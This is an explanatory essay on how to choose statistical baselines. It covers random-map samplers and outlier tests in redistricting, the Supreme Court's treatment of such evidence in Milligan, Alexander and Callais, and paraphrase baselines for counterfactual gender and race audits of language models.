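Suppose a legislature adopts the four blocks, and an analyst uses the length of the district borders as the statistic. This map's borders separate 8 pairs of neighbouring squares, while those of every other map separate at least 10. In a large reference set with uniform probabilities, the p-value is about 1/117, or 0.009, so the map is an outlier. With tree weights, the p-value is 0.39, so the map is ordinary. The p-values can differ this much even when both samplers work correctly.

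Tree weighting is the better of the two for most purposes, because the alternative means comparing with maps that the law disfavours. It is harder to defend exactly how strongly tree weighting favours compact maps. State laws that call for compact districts don't specify how much more likely a compact map should be, so they don't justify a factor of 256.

### Tests that work without mixing

An analyst who has chosen a reference distribution may still be unable to run the chain long enough to sample from it. Two tests work without such a long run. One is Besag and Clifford's, the method with the hidden hub described earlier, but when its runs are short, all the sampled maps resemble the enacted one, so the test may miss a real gerrymander.

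In *Assessing Significance in a Markov Chain Without Mixing* (2017), Chikina, Frieze and Pegden proposed a test that needs only a single run. The analyst starts a reversible chain at the enacted map and computes the statistic for every map it visits. If at most a share ε of the maps on the run, counting the enacted one, are at least as extreme as the enacted map, that map is an ε-outlier. They proved that a map drawn from the chain's long-run distribution has a chance of at most

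sqrt(2ε)

of being an ε-outlier, however slowly the chain mixes.

The square root comes from considering two runs together. Let q be the chance that a map drawn from the long-run distribution is an ε-outlier on a run that starts from it. Because the chain is reversible, a run into the map's past behaves like a run into its future. If two separate runs start from the map, one in each direction, the chance that it is an outlier on both is at least q². The two runs join into one long run with the map somewhere inside it, and at most a share 2ε of the positions on any stretch of a run can hold maps that extreme. So q² is at most 2ε, and q is at most sqrt(2ε).

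If ε is one in a million, the bound on the p-value is sqrt(0.000002), or about 0.0014. With independent draws the p-value would have been about one in a million, so the analyst accepts a much larger p-value to avoid having to prove that the chain mixes. To get a p-value below 0.05, the map must be among the most extreme 1 in 800 on its run.

Pegden ran a reversible chain for a trillion steps as an expert witness against Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map. Wendy Tam Cho, the expert on the other side, objected that the chain had explored only maps close to that one and could not have produced a representative sample of all valid maps. McCartan and Imai point out that the kind of p-value he calculated doesn't require a representative sample. Her objection would be a good one if the run were used to estimate how many seats a typical map gives each party.

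Neither test shows that the reference distribution is fair. Both test the hypothesis that the enacted map was a draw from the chain's long-run distribution, which the analyst chose when designing the chain. If a chain on the 4 x 4 grid is designed to sample uniformly, even a perfect test will flag the four blocks. DeFord and colleagues likewise write that such methods avoid the mixing problem but still depend on the design of the distribution and on the user's choices.

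A rejection by the single-run test can still be some evidence of intent, even if nobody would defend the chain's long-run distribution as an ideal. If nearly every small random change to a map reduces one party's advantage, the map looks finely tuned. The evidence is weaker if the legislature was pursuing a legitimate aim that also happens to favor the party, such as keeping cities whole, and the chain ignored that aim.

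### How much the settings matter

Samplers with different distributions might still flag the same maps as outliers if those maps are extreme enough. Najt and colleagues call this the *extreme outlier hypothesis*. In its reasonable form, it holds that nobody could build two baselines that both withstand scrutiny from hostile experts and yet flag different extreme outliers. In 2019 they suspected that a consensus was forming around the hypothesis, but they also gave an example that casts doubt on it.

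Najt and colleagues compared two ways of drawing a random spanning tree. The first picks every tree with equal probability. The second gives every edge a random weight and takes the tree with the lowest total, called the *minimum spanning tree*. They used each method to cut a 36 x 36 grid into two districts. One party's voters filled the left 60 per cent of the grid, so that party always won at least one seat. On the plain grid, both methods gave it the second seat in about 35 per cent of 1,000 maps. The researchers then added diagonal edges in two bands that reached in from the sides, as if more of the precincts there shared borders. On one such graph, the party won both seats in 19 per cent of the maps from the first method and 0.3 per cent of those from the second. A map that gave the party both seats would be unremarkable among the first method's maps but an extreme outlier among the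 second's. Local officials draw precincts in many states, and Najt and colleagues worry that these officials could shift the baseline by redrawing precincts, which the researchers call "metamandering".

Such an artificial graph doesn't show how large the differences are in practice. To study real states, Tapp and colleagues used recombination to draw 315 reference sets, covering congressional districts and both legislative chambers in Florida, Illinois, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin. Each set holds 20,000 maps. For most sets, they ran a chain of 50 million steps and kept every 2,500th map.

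The default method picks districts to merge by choosing a random border edge, which favours pairs with a long shared border, and it uses minimum spanning trees. Other versions varied how the program picks the pair, how it draws the tree, how far district populations may differ, and how much extra weight it gives to edges that cross county lines. Extra weight makes the districts follow counties more closely. One further version was reversible.

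This table gives the change in the average map compared with the default. The second column is for the version that picks all pairs and all trees with equal probability, and the third is for the strongest county surcharge:

| Measure | Population limit: largest change | Equal pairs and trees: average / largest | County surcharge: average / largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 0.09 | −0.01 / +0.56 | +0.10 / +0.74 |
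| Competitive seats | 0.12 | +0.20 / +0.88 | −0.12 / −2.76 |
| Black-majority districts | 0.03 | −0.21 / −0.44 | +0.13 / +0.40 |
| Average winning margin (percentage points) | 0.02 | −0.14 / −0.29 | +0.23 / +0.86 |

The population limit made almost no difference to any measure. Changing the other settings sometimes gave one party more seats and sometimes the other, and these changes nearly canceled out across the states. They can still matter in a dispute about a single state, though. The largest change in competitive seats was in Wisconsin's lower house, which has 99 seats.

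Most of these shifts are under one seat, so a map several seats away from everything in the reference set would probably stay an outlier under any of the settings. For less extreme maps, a small shift in the average can change the p-value substantially, because p-values depend on the tail of the distribution. Suppose the number of seats follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one seat. A map three seats above the average has a p-value of about 0.0013. If another setting moves the average half a seat towards the map, the p-value rises to about 0.006. Tapp and colleagues compared averages and whole distributions but not p-values for enacted maps, and they didn't test reference sets from sequential Monte Carlo, so their results don't settle the extreme outlier hypothesis.

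They also estimate how many independent draws each reference set is worth. If γ is the correlation between a map's score and that of the next map kept, a set of n maps is worth about

n(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.9 reduces 20,000 maps to about 1,050. For the ordinary versions γ was usually below 0.1 and the loss was small. For the reversible version, 20,000 maps of New York's lower house were worth only 46 on the worst-mixing measure, even though that chain ran for a billion steps. It is the only one of their samplers with an exactly known distribution, and it was by far the slowest to mix. They looked for a faster version that could stand in for it and found none that matched it closely enough on every measure.

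### The Alabama study

A recent study of Alabama shows how much an analyst may have to decide when building a baseline. Ford and Spiwak (2026) wrote *Redistricting After Callais* after a Supreme Court decision in April 2026 restricted the use of race in drawing districts. They used McCartan and Imai's software to draw 100,000 maps of Alabama's seven congressional districts without any data on race or party. Both work for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, and they describe the study as exploratory and a proof of concept.

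Black residents make up about a quarter of Alabama's population. Only two of the 100,000 maps had a district with a Black majority, and none had two such districts. In 69 maps per 100,000, at least one district was 47 per cent Black or more. Ford and Spiwak then added voting data, using an average of recent statewide elections. Republicans won all seven seats in 24.7 per cent of the maps, Democrats won one in 71.1 per cent, and Democrats won two in 4.2 per cent. (The introduction puts the Republican sweep at 24.2 per cent of the reference set. That figure in fact covers only the maps that pass a test for extreme racial composition and keep two Gulf Coast counties together.)

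If the draws were independent, the standard error of the 24.7 per cent would be about 0.14 percentage points. The two Black-majority maps are a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 14,000, which is tiny in any case. Two separate runs agreed closely. Sampling error is therefore not the main worry, even allowing for some copying between maps. (The Supreme Court's complaint that such samples cover too small a share of all possible maps belongs with the court cases.)

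The choices behind the reference distribution matter more. Ford and Spiwak allowed district populations to deviate by 1 per cent, although Alabama aims for almost exact equality. This probably makes little difference, judging by the results of Tapp and colleagues, though they didn't study Alabama. Ford and Spiwak also built their maps from 3,921 census block groups. Real mapmakers use smaller census blocks, which let them fine-tune a district's composition. Ford and Spiwak therefore can't rule out that block-level maps would reach a Black majority a little more often.

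The count of Republican sweeps depends on a sharp cut-off at half the vote. In one sweep map that Ford and Spiwak single out for its good properties, Democrats get 49 per cent of the vote in their strongest district, so a small swing would give them a seat.

Ford and Spiwak's most contestable choice was to leave out any preference for preserving the cores of existing districts. Alabama's guidelines allow mapmakers to preserve cores but don't require it. Ford and Spiwak reason that earlier mapmakers drew those cores with race in mind, so keeping them would bring race into a baseline that is supposed to exclude it, as in the Narcissus effect. But legislatures often have ordinary reasons to keep districts stable, such as sparing voters a change of representative, and a baseline that ignores cores makes any map that keeps them look more unusual than it is.

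Ford and Spiwak report in a footnote that adding constraints on cores and incumbents changed none of their results. They give no figures, and the effect of such a constraint depends heavily on its strength. The state's 2021 map had a district that was 54 per cent Black. A sampler that had to keep nearly all of that district would produce Black-majority districts very often, while one that only slightly favoured keeping it would rarely produce them. McCartan and Imai's formula represents a preference for the old map as a penalty within J, and the analyst sets its strength.

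Ford and Spiwak also searched specifically for maps with high Black shares in two districts. Starting from a valid map, their program proposed small changes along district borders and kept only those that raised the combined Black share of the two districts where it was highest. It worked in short bursts, each starting from the best map in the previous burst. With 3,000 maps, it got close to the legislature's 2023 map, in which those two districts are 50.7 and 39.9 per cent Black. None of the 100,000 random maps had been similar to the legislature's.

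The search also never came close to the map that a federal court had imposed, in which two districts are 50.7 and 47.3 per cent Black. Either the search got stuck or that map breaks one of the rules set for the search.

Ford and Spiwak conclude that the 2021 map, the 2023 map and the court's map all show signs of race-conscious drawing, because all three lie far outside the reference set. This is plausible, and for the court's map hardly in dispute. But the result shows only that the maps are very unlikely under these particular rules. They would also be unlikely if the mapmakers had followed a non-racial aim that the rules omit.

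Ford and Spiwak also conclude that Republicans could win every seat without blatant gerrymandering, by choosing one of the thousands of race-blind maps that produce a sweep. But a legislature that picks a map because it produces a sweep is drawing lines for partisan advantage. An outlier test on seats would not detect this, since about a quarter of the maps in the reference set give the same result. Ford and Spiwak recognise this problem for race, noting that a map drawn with race in mind can be identical to one from the race-blind sample, but it applies to party as well.

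## Random district maps before the US Supreme Court

In 2019, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the US Supreme Court closed the federal courts to complaints about partisan gerrymandering. They could still hear complaints about race, many of which relied on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress amended that section in 1982 to forbid electoral rules that give a racial group "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect representatives of their choice. Lawyers call this *vote dilution*. A legislature can dilute a group's vote by packing, or by *cracking*, which means splitting the group's voters among several districts so that they lose in all of them. But the section also denies any right to seats in proportion to population, so a court needs another baseline to judge whether a group has "less" opportunity.

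Judge Frank Easterbrook, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, raised this problem in 2008, when Latino voters challenged the ward map of Aurora, Illinois. He asked what benchmark should be used to judge whether a map dilutes votes, and proposed having a computer draw 1,000 ward maps without data on race. If 90 per cent of them had one safe Latino ward, as the city's own map did, the city had not diluted the Latino vote. If at least half had three wards that Latino voters could carry, a court might sensibly conclude that it had. Duchin and Spencer (2021), in *Models, Race, and the Law*, note that he did not say how far from the median a lawful map may lie.

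### The median as a standard

Duchin and Spencer were replying to *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* (2021), by Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos. Judges used rough proportionality as their standard. Chen and Stephanopoulos expected a conservative Supreme Court to replace it with a race-blind standard, and they calculated the effects of that change without recommending it. They evaluated 38,000 random maps across 19 states and counted the *opportunity districts* in each, where minority voters could elect the candidate they prefer. They compared the count in each state's real map with the median of its random maps. Alabama had 27 Black opportunity districts, four more than the median, and Florida had seven Hispanic ones, three fewer. They concluded that most of the real state-house maps overrepresent minority voters relative to the race-blind baseline.

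Duchin and Spencer compare this with testing a coin. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives exactly 500 heads only about 2.5 per cent of the time. A coin that gives 586 is probably biased, but nobody could say that a coin with 504 heads is fairer than one with 508. Similarly, a reference set shows which counts are ordinary and which are very unusual, but it gives no reason to rank the ordinary ones by their distance from the median. Anyone who says that a map overrepresents a group because it has one more district than the median is treating the most typical map as the fairest.

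The counts were also unreliable. Because ballots are secret, Chen and Stephanopoulos had to estimate how each racial group votes from local totals, a technique called *ecological inference*. They used a single election, the 2012 presidential race, and found 46 opportunity districts among the 150 in the Texas House. By changing four settings of the estimate, Duchin and Spencer got counts from 34 to 51 for the same map. Their reply also shows that a quirk in the estimate can change the real map's count without changing the random maps' counts, although Chen and Stephanopoulos had argued that it would affect both alike. With errors of that size, an apparent excess of four districts may not be real.

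Duchin and Spencer add that Chen and Stephanopoulos applied the same strict filter against splitting counties in every state, although Illinois and Delaware have no rule about counties, and that they reported no check on whether their samples were representative. (Duchin helped to develop recombination, the sampler that Chen and Stephanopoulos borrowed.)

None of this is an objection to random maps as such. Duchin and Spencer themselves drew two million maps, without regard to race, for each level of government that has districts in each of 20 states, 114 million in all. None of the maps had a number of majority-Black districts proportional to the state's Black population. Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina are each more than a quarter Black, yet the median congressional map in each had no majority-Black district. Only six of Louisiana's two million congressional maps had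 one. Districts drawn at random tend to resemble the state as a whole, so a group that makes up 30 per cent of the state's population can fall short of a majority in every district.

Duchin and Spencer warn that a race-blind standard would therefore devastate minority representation. They also doubt that it is neutral, because the random lines run through neighbourhoods that housing discrimination helped to shape. This is another case of the Narcissus effect, since the sampler holds fixed where people live, which is partly a result of past discrimination. Whether that counts against the standard depends on what Section 2 is for. A judge will want to hold residence fixed if they think it guards only against discrimination in drawing the lines, but not if they think it protects voters from the combined effect of lines and history.

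### Alabama's race-neutral benchmark

Alabama's 2021 map had one majority-Black district out of seven. The voters who challenged it relied on a test from *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Plaintiffs must show that the minority is large and compact enough to form a majority in an additional, reasonably drawn district, that it votes as a bloc, and that the white majority usually votes as a bloc to defeat the minority's preferred candidates. The court then weighs all the circumstances, including the state's history of discrimination. To meet the first condition, plaintiffs submit *illustrative maps*. The Alabama plaintiffs submitted eleven, each with two majority-Black districts.

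In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts described the alternative test that Alabama proposed. A mapmaker would generate millions of maps that follow traditional criteria and ignore race, then take the median or average number of majority-minority districts as the *race-neutral benchmark*. Under this test, if the state's own map had a similar number, the state could not have abridged anyone's vote on account of race. Plaintiffs would also have to draw their illustrative maps without basing them on race, and prove that only race could explain any gap between the state's map and the benchmark.

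Alabama took its figures from the plaintiffs' experts. Duchin had drawn two million race-blind maps of the state for an academic article, and Kosuke Imai, one of the developers of the sequential Monte Carlo method, had drawn 30,000 for the case. None of these maps had two majority-Black districts.

The Supreme Court rejected the benchmark by five votes to four. Roberts's main reason was that Section 2 concerns discriminatory effects, not intent. A map can have such effects even if nobody considered race while drawing it, so resembling race-blind maps does not make it lawful. The statute also requires courts to weigh all the circumstances, but under Alabama's test a single comparison would decide the case. Finally, Alabama's test required plaintiffs to show that only race could explain the gap. This was stricter than the rule in cases about intent, where plaintiffs need not prove that race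 was the sole motive.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a claim of dilution needs an undiluted, race-neutral benchmark. He thought the experts' random maps "surely probative". He also objected that the illustrative maps had been drawn to include two districts more than 50 per cent Black, so race had predominated in maps meant to prove a racial harm. Roberts replied that every illustrative map since *Gingles* had been drawn with such a target, because the first step is to determine whether another majority-minority district is possible. Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion.

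Thomas had a point that an illustrative map shows only that a map with more majority-Black districts exists, which can be true even if the state's map is entirely typical. Roberts largely accepted this. He wrote that a departure from the illustrative map shows only that a disparate effect is possible, and he relied on the rest of the *Gingles* test to establish whether the effect is real.

### Two million maps out of a trillion trillion

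Roberts also thought the benchmark would fail in practice. Alabama had stressed that none of two million maps contained two majority-Black districts. Roberts answered that two million "is not many maps at all", because experts put the number of possible maps of the state in the "trillion trillions" at least. He asked what the next million maps would show, or the next billion.

As statistics, this is mistaken, for the same reason that a thousand draws can suffice in a space of 10^600 portfolios. Strictly, an analyst whose draws contain no repeats should correct for the share of all the maps that they make up, by multiplying the standard error by roughly

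sqrt(1 − n/N),

where n is the number of maps drawn and N the number that exist. If the sample holds half of all the maps, the factor is 0.71. If it holds two million out of 10^24, the factor differs from 1 by one part in 10^18. Sampling a large share would make the estimate somewhat more precise, but sampling a tiny share doesn't spoil it.

If 1.5 maps in every million had two majority-Black districts, two million independent draws would miss all of them only about 5 per cent of the time. Duchin's maps came from a Markov chain, so they were equivalent to fewer independent draws, but Alabama's benchmark was a median or an average, and a few thousand independent draws are plenty to estimate either. If the chain had mixed, the next million maps would have looked much like the last million. Roberts cited Duchin and Spencer for the statement that a comprehensive survey of all the maps is impossible,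 but in their next paragraph they explain that Markov chains can explore the space of possible maps anyway.

The size of the space does matter for whether a suitable map exists. At a rate of one in a million, 10^24 maps would include 10^18 with two majority-Black districts, even if none turned up in the sample. Roberts made the opposite slip in a footnote. He noted Duchin's testimony that, with 2020 census data, her randomised algorithms had found maps with two majority-Black districts in "literally thousands of different ways", and concluded that the plaintiffs would satisfy even a race-blind standard. But thousands of successes show only that such maps exist. Roberts did not say how many attempts they took or whether the search favoured them, and both facts are needed to compare them with the benchmark.

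Roberts had a stronger objection to the choices behind the sample. A mapmaker has to weigh compactness, county lines, incumbents, communities of interest and more, and there are dozens of competing measures of compactness alone. Different choices can change the median, and neither Alabama nor the statute provided a rule for making them. He also quoted three experts in computational redistricting, who warned that existing algorithms do not consistently identify an average or median map, a problem that drawing more maps with the same algorithm would not fix. He also criticized the maps in the case, because Duchin's relied on the 2010 census and neither Duchin nor the other expert had tried to keep communities of interest together.

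These faults may not have changed the answer in Alabama, since Ford and Spiwak's later sample also had no map with two majority-Black districts, but they could in a closer case. A median is usually a whole number of districts, so even a shift of less than half a district, like those Tapp and colleagues found, can change it from two to one and make a suspect map acceptable. The Supreme Court did not ban such evidence. Roberts wrote that algorithmic maps are not categorically irrelevant, but that courts should be cautious before treating them as all but decisive.

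### Twenty thousand maps without politics

A year later, in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), it was the state's opponents who used random maps. They presented 20,000 simulated maps to argue that race had driven the lines of a congressional district around Charleston. Their main claim was *racial gerrymandering* rather than vote dilution. Racial gerrymandering violates the Constitution if race was the legislature's predominant motive. The state answered that it had wanted a safer Republican seat.

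The simulations had no data on party. Black voters in South Carolina mostly support Democrats, so a mapmaker who moves Democrats out of a district will also move out many Black voters, whatever the motive. At most, the simulations could show that the real lines would be unlikely if the legislature had ignored both race and party. Writing for the majority, Justice Samuel Alito held that such evidence does not disentangle race from politics. He added that an algorithm can control for partisan preferences as easily as for compactness and county splits.

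His criticism of the statistics was sound. If a null model leaves out two possible causes, a result that departs from it could be due to either. The remedy is to keep only the random maps that are about as good for Republicans as the real map, and check whether the real map's racial make-up still stands out. But this works only if different maps can reach the same partisan result in different ways. If every map that helps Republicans enough also moves the same Black voters, the real map will not look unusual, even if the legislature did act because of race.

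### The state's own criteria

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that claims under Section 2 must also separate race from politics. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and its 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge held that this map probably violated Section 2. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and another group of voters challenged it as a racial gerrymander. The Court agreed, holding that Section 2 had never required the second district and that nothing therefore justified using race to draw it.

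Alito, again writing for the majority, took his baseline from the words "other members of the electorate". He imagined a randomly selected voter, whose chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else is in the district, and so on the criteria the state used to draw it. Alito described these criteria as the parameters of an algorithm. Some are compulsory, such as the number of districts and nearly equal populations. The legislature may add others, such as keeping close to the old map, leaving counties whole, protecting incumbents or helping a party. A voter's opportunity is "whatever opportunity results" from applying the permissible criteria, and Section 2 entitles a minority voter to "nothing less and nothing more".

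A state is liable only if the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Random maps can still support such an inference. In Alito's example, a state's own algorithm yields numerous maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting them all.

Plaintiffs now may not use race as a criterion in drawing illustrative maps, and the maps must achieve all the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones, as well as the state's own map does. The maps in the Louisiana case failed because they did not protect the state's leading Republicans, as the state had wanted. The plaintiffs' preferred map put one of them, Julia Letlow, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

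The standards compare as follows:

| | What the state's map is compared with | May race play a part in drawing it? | Must it meet the state's partisan goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Milligan* (2023) | Plaintiffs' illustrative maps | Yes, within limits (four justices) | Not at issue |
| Alabama's proposal | Median or average of many random maps | No | No |
| *Callais* (2026) | Plaintiffs' illustrative maps | No | Yes |

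Alito denied that the Court had overruled *Milligan*. He wrote that the case was only about whether Alabama's novel evidentiary standard required a change to precedent. Alabama had not defended its map as a way to reach partisan goals, so the Court had no reason to consider whether plaintiffs must separate race from politics. The Court had also left open whether race-based districting could continue indefinitely as conditions changed.

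Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that Alabama's benchmark and the new requirements both rest on the idea that race-neutral reasons for a map should defeat a claim. In *Milligan*, the Court rejected the benchmark because Section 2 liability depends on a map's effects, and she argued that the same reason defeats the new requirements. Her argument about the reasoning of *Milligan* is stronger than Alito's. He can reply that the Court never decided there what to do when a state openly argues that its aims were partisan, and that the passage allowing race in illustrative maps lacked a fifth vote.

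### Who sets the parameters

The criteria in the state's algorithm do not by themselves determine what voters can expect, though the Supreme Court writes as if they did. Many lawful maps may satisfy the criteria equally well, so someone must also choose a reference distribution over those maps to say what opportunity "results" from the criteria, as the 117 ways of dividing the 4 x 4 grid showed. Alito's example is also incomplete, because it does not specify whether "numerous" refers to a count or a share. One millionth of 10^24 maps is 10^18 maps, but a negligible share.

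The ban on using race also makes it difficult for a plaintiff to produce a suitable map, as the law requires. A directed search for Black majorities, like Ford and Spiwak's, uses race, while a sampler that ignores race finds them only by chance. In Duchin and Spencer's Louisiana sample, only three maps per million had even one majority-Black district, and that was before any requirement to protect incumbents. Perhaps a plaintiff may generate maps without using race and then choose one for its racial make-up, but Kagan complained that the majority left unclear what counts as using race.

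Alito reasoned that if a suitable map exists, plaintiffs with modern computers can easily find it, so their failure to produce one counts against them. This argument is less convincing because plaintiffs could not use the computers to look for such a map. The Supreme Court had taken a different view of the technology in 2023, when Roberts quoted the federal government's warning that only a small group of university researchers could run such simulations.

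There is still a good case for including the state's criteria in the baseline. A null model should include every permitted cause except the one under test. If partisan advantage is lawful and the court is looking for racial discrimination, a baseline without politics will produce false positives. A baseline should also follow the rules that mapmakers work under. Duchin and Spencer themselves criticised Chen and Stephanopoulos for imposing one county filter on states with different laws. Somebody also has to choose among the criteria, as Roberts pointed out in *Milligan*. Elected legislators have a stronger claim to do so than expert witnesses, and judges who replaced a legislature's lawful aims with their own would be deciding policy.

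Kagan countered with the example of a round county in the middle of a state. The county is 90 per cent Black and votes heavily Democratic, while the rest of the state is 90 per cent white and votes heavily Republican. The county used to be one of six districts, but the legislature cuts it into six wedges and adds one to each of six Republican districts. Suppose that a race-blind sampler, programmed to respect county lines, keeps the county whole in 990 of 1,000 maps. Only the other ten, like the state's map, have no majority-Black district, so the Monte Carlo p-value is 11/1,001, or about 0.011. If the state then says it wants six safe Republican seats, the analyst has to discard all 990 maps, because no map with a majority-Black district can deliver them. None of the remaining maps has a majority-Black district, so the p-value becomes 1.

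Fixing the totals had the same effect in the example of ten species on ten islands, where competition had shaped the totals. There the ecologist chose what to fix, but a state accused of discrimination can now choose the parameters of its own baseline. Kagan expects states to do so even where racial groups disagree within one party. A legislature could say it wanted to protect a certain incumbent, keep a district as competitive as before, or leave its core intact. With enough such goals, the only map that meets them all may be the one the state enacted. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to let a state defeat a claim by pointing to its previous map, since the state could then use one discriminatory map to defend the next. In 2026 it listed minimal change from the old map among the criteria that a state may choose.

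Some of this danger comes from letting a state name its goals after it has drawn the map. A court could require the state to record its goals beforehand, and could check whether the enacted map follows them. Alito demands that the plaintiffs' maps serve the state's goals as well as its own map does, but he sets no deadline for declaring them. A deadline would stop a state from inventing reasons to fit a finished map. It would not help the voters in Kagan's round county, because the legislature there could announce its partisan aim in advance and still split them six ways.

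Kagan's deeper objection is that Congress wrote Section 2 to reach discriminatory effects, so a baseline built to detect intent tests for the wrong thing, however carefully it is set. Even if Alito is right that intent is what matters, random maps can't reveal it where race and party coincide almost perfectly, because mapmakers with either motive would draw the same lines. The case then depends on the burden of proof, and under *Callais* the plaintiff loses if either politics or race could explain a district's shape.

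## What to compare with when gender or race is swapped in a prompt

An auditor can easily rerun a language model with a person's gender or race changed, whereas nobody can rerun a legislature with its voters' races exchanged. For example, the auditor can submit a medical case about a man, resubmit it with the man changed to a woman, and compare the two answers. Two inputs that should differ in only one attribute are a *counterfactual pair*. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino et al., 2025) calls a model fair with respect to an attribute if its output is the same for both inputs in every such pair.

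The design comes from experiments on employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, some under distinctively white names and others under distinctively Black ones. The white names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a similar experiment from 2022 that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. A recruiter who got the same résumé under two names would notice, so these experiments had to compare averages over many applications. A language model can judge both versions separately, so an auditor can compare its two judgments of each résumé.

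Language models often change their answers when someone merely rewords the question, so a change in the answer after a swap may have nothing to do with gender or race.

### Swapping gender and rewording a sentence

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference, and swapped every gendered word. They tested two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of the questions, which looks like serious gender bias. Then they had another language model, GPT-5.2, reword one sentence of each original question and leave the gender alone. The answers changed almost as often:

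| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by rewording | p-value for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% (137) | 14.1% (130) | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% (68) | 6.0% (55) | 0.038 |

The *paraphrase baseline* is the change in a model's output when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Like the ecologists' shuffled tables, it serves as a null model, because it shows how much the answers change when gender stays the same. In the smaller model, swapping gender does not clearly change the output more than rewording does. In the larger model it does, though only slightly. The estimated excess is 0.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The larger model's answers also vary much less under rewording, which makes a small effect of gender easier to detect, so the two conclusions may differ only because the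 smaller model's estimate is noisier.

Yang and colleagues explain the problem with an idea from epidemiology. A drug experiment has a clear meaning only if every version of the treatment has the same effect, or if the experimenter specifies the version. One can also change a patient's gender in a prompt in many ways, such as swapping the pronouns, changing the first name or adding a line that states the gender, and each changes the text differently. The edit is therefore a *compound treatment*, which combines the attribute with the text that expresses it. The paraphrase baseline estimates the effect of a change in text alone.

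### Matching the length of the edit

Rewording is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much of the text as the swap does. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reword 100 medical cases at five levels, changing from 5 to 60 per cent of the *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They asked Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model whether each patient could manage at home. Its answers changed in about 6 per cent of cases at the lowest level and 14 per cent at the highest. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite can therefore make a biased model look unbiased.

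Their remedy is to match the size of the edits case by case. They measure the share of tokens that the gender swap changes and tell GPT-5.2 to change the same share without altering the meaning. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If it fails, they keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target. In one case, a 28-year-old woman gets an ache in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58, so the matching paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.

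Matching worked for 98 per cent of the edits that swapped or removed gender. It often failed for edits that rewrote the case in a more emotional style, because some of these replaced or added more tokens than the original contained. Those edits are compared with a baseline that is too small, so their effects look larger than they should.

### Why probabilities reveal more than changed answers

Counting changed answers throws away much of the data. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a man and 0.85 for a woman. The most likely answer is "yes" both times, so the count records no change. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure how far the probabilities move. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after an edit, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

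KL(P, Q) = Σ P(k) log[P(k)/Q(k)],

summed over the possible answers k. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it has no upper limit. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

With base-2 logarithms, the JSD ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, M gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, and the JSD is about 0.021.

The test then compares the two edits question by question. For question i, let d be the divergence that an edit causes, and take

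Δᵢ = d(gender swap) − d(paraphrase).

A one-sided t-test checks whether the average Δᵢ is above zero. Subtracting within each question matters because some questions are close calls whose answers shift under any edit.

In simulations where Yang and colleagues planted effects of known size, the two divergences detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers nearly always missed. The difference is largest when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B recommended tests or a specialist for 99 of 100 patients, so hardly any answer was close enough to the threshold to change, but the probabilities could still move. With no planted effect, the statistical tests gave false alarms about 4 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent. But computing the divergences requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release.

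### What happened to the earlier findings

MedPerturb is a set of medical cases that other researchers had used to argue that gender and writing style sway language models more than they sway human experts. Yang and colleagues retested 100 of its cases on two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the wording uncertain or colourful, and then asked three yes-or-no questions about treatment. With five measures, this came to 120 tests. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant effect in the 60 tests that involved gender and only five significant effects in the rest, all from colourful wording on the smaller model.

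They also used a weaker null, the variation in a model's answers when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. They drew ten answers to the original case and ten to the edited one, then shuffled the twenty between the two groups 10,000 times to see how large a difference arises by chance. Each edit has six combinations of question and model, and these are the numbers in which it had a significant effect:

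| Edit | Compared with repeated sampling | Compared with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Wording made uncertain | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Wording made colourful | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

An auditor who had only sampled repeatedly would have reported that gender affects the larger model's decisions. (The two columns also use different statistics, so changing the null may not account for the whole drop.)

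The second re-analysis is less convincing. Q-Pain is a set of 50 cases in which a model decides whether to give a patient pain relief. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and made 28 pairwise comparisons among eight groups of patients defined by race and gender. Five were significant, and three of these showed a higher probability of refusal for Asian men. In four of the five, rewording the case also had a significant effect, which Yang and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that race was responsible.

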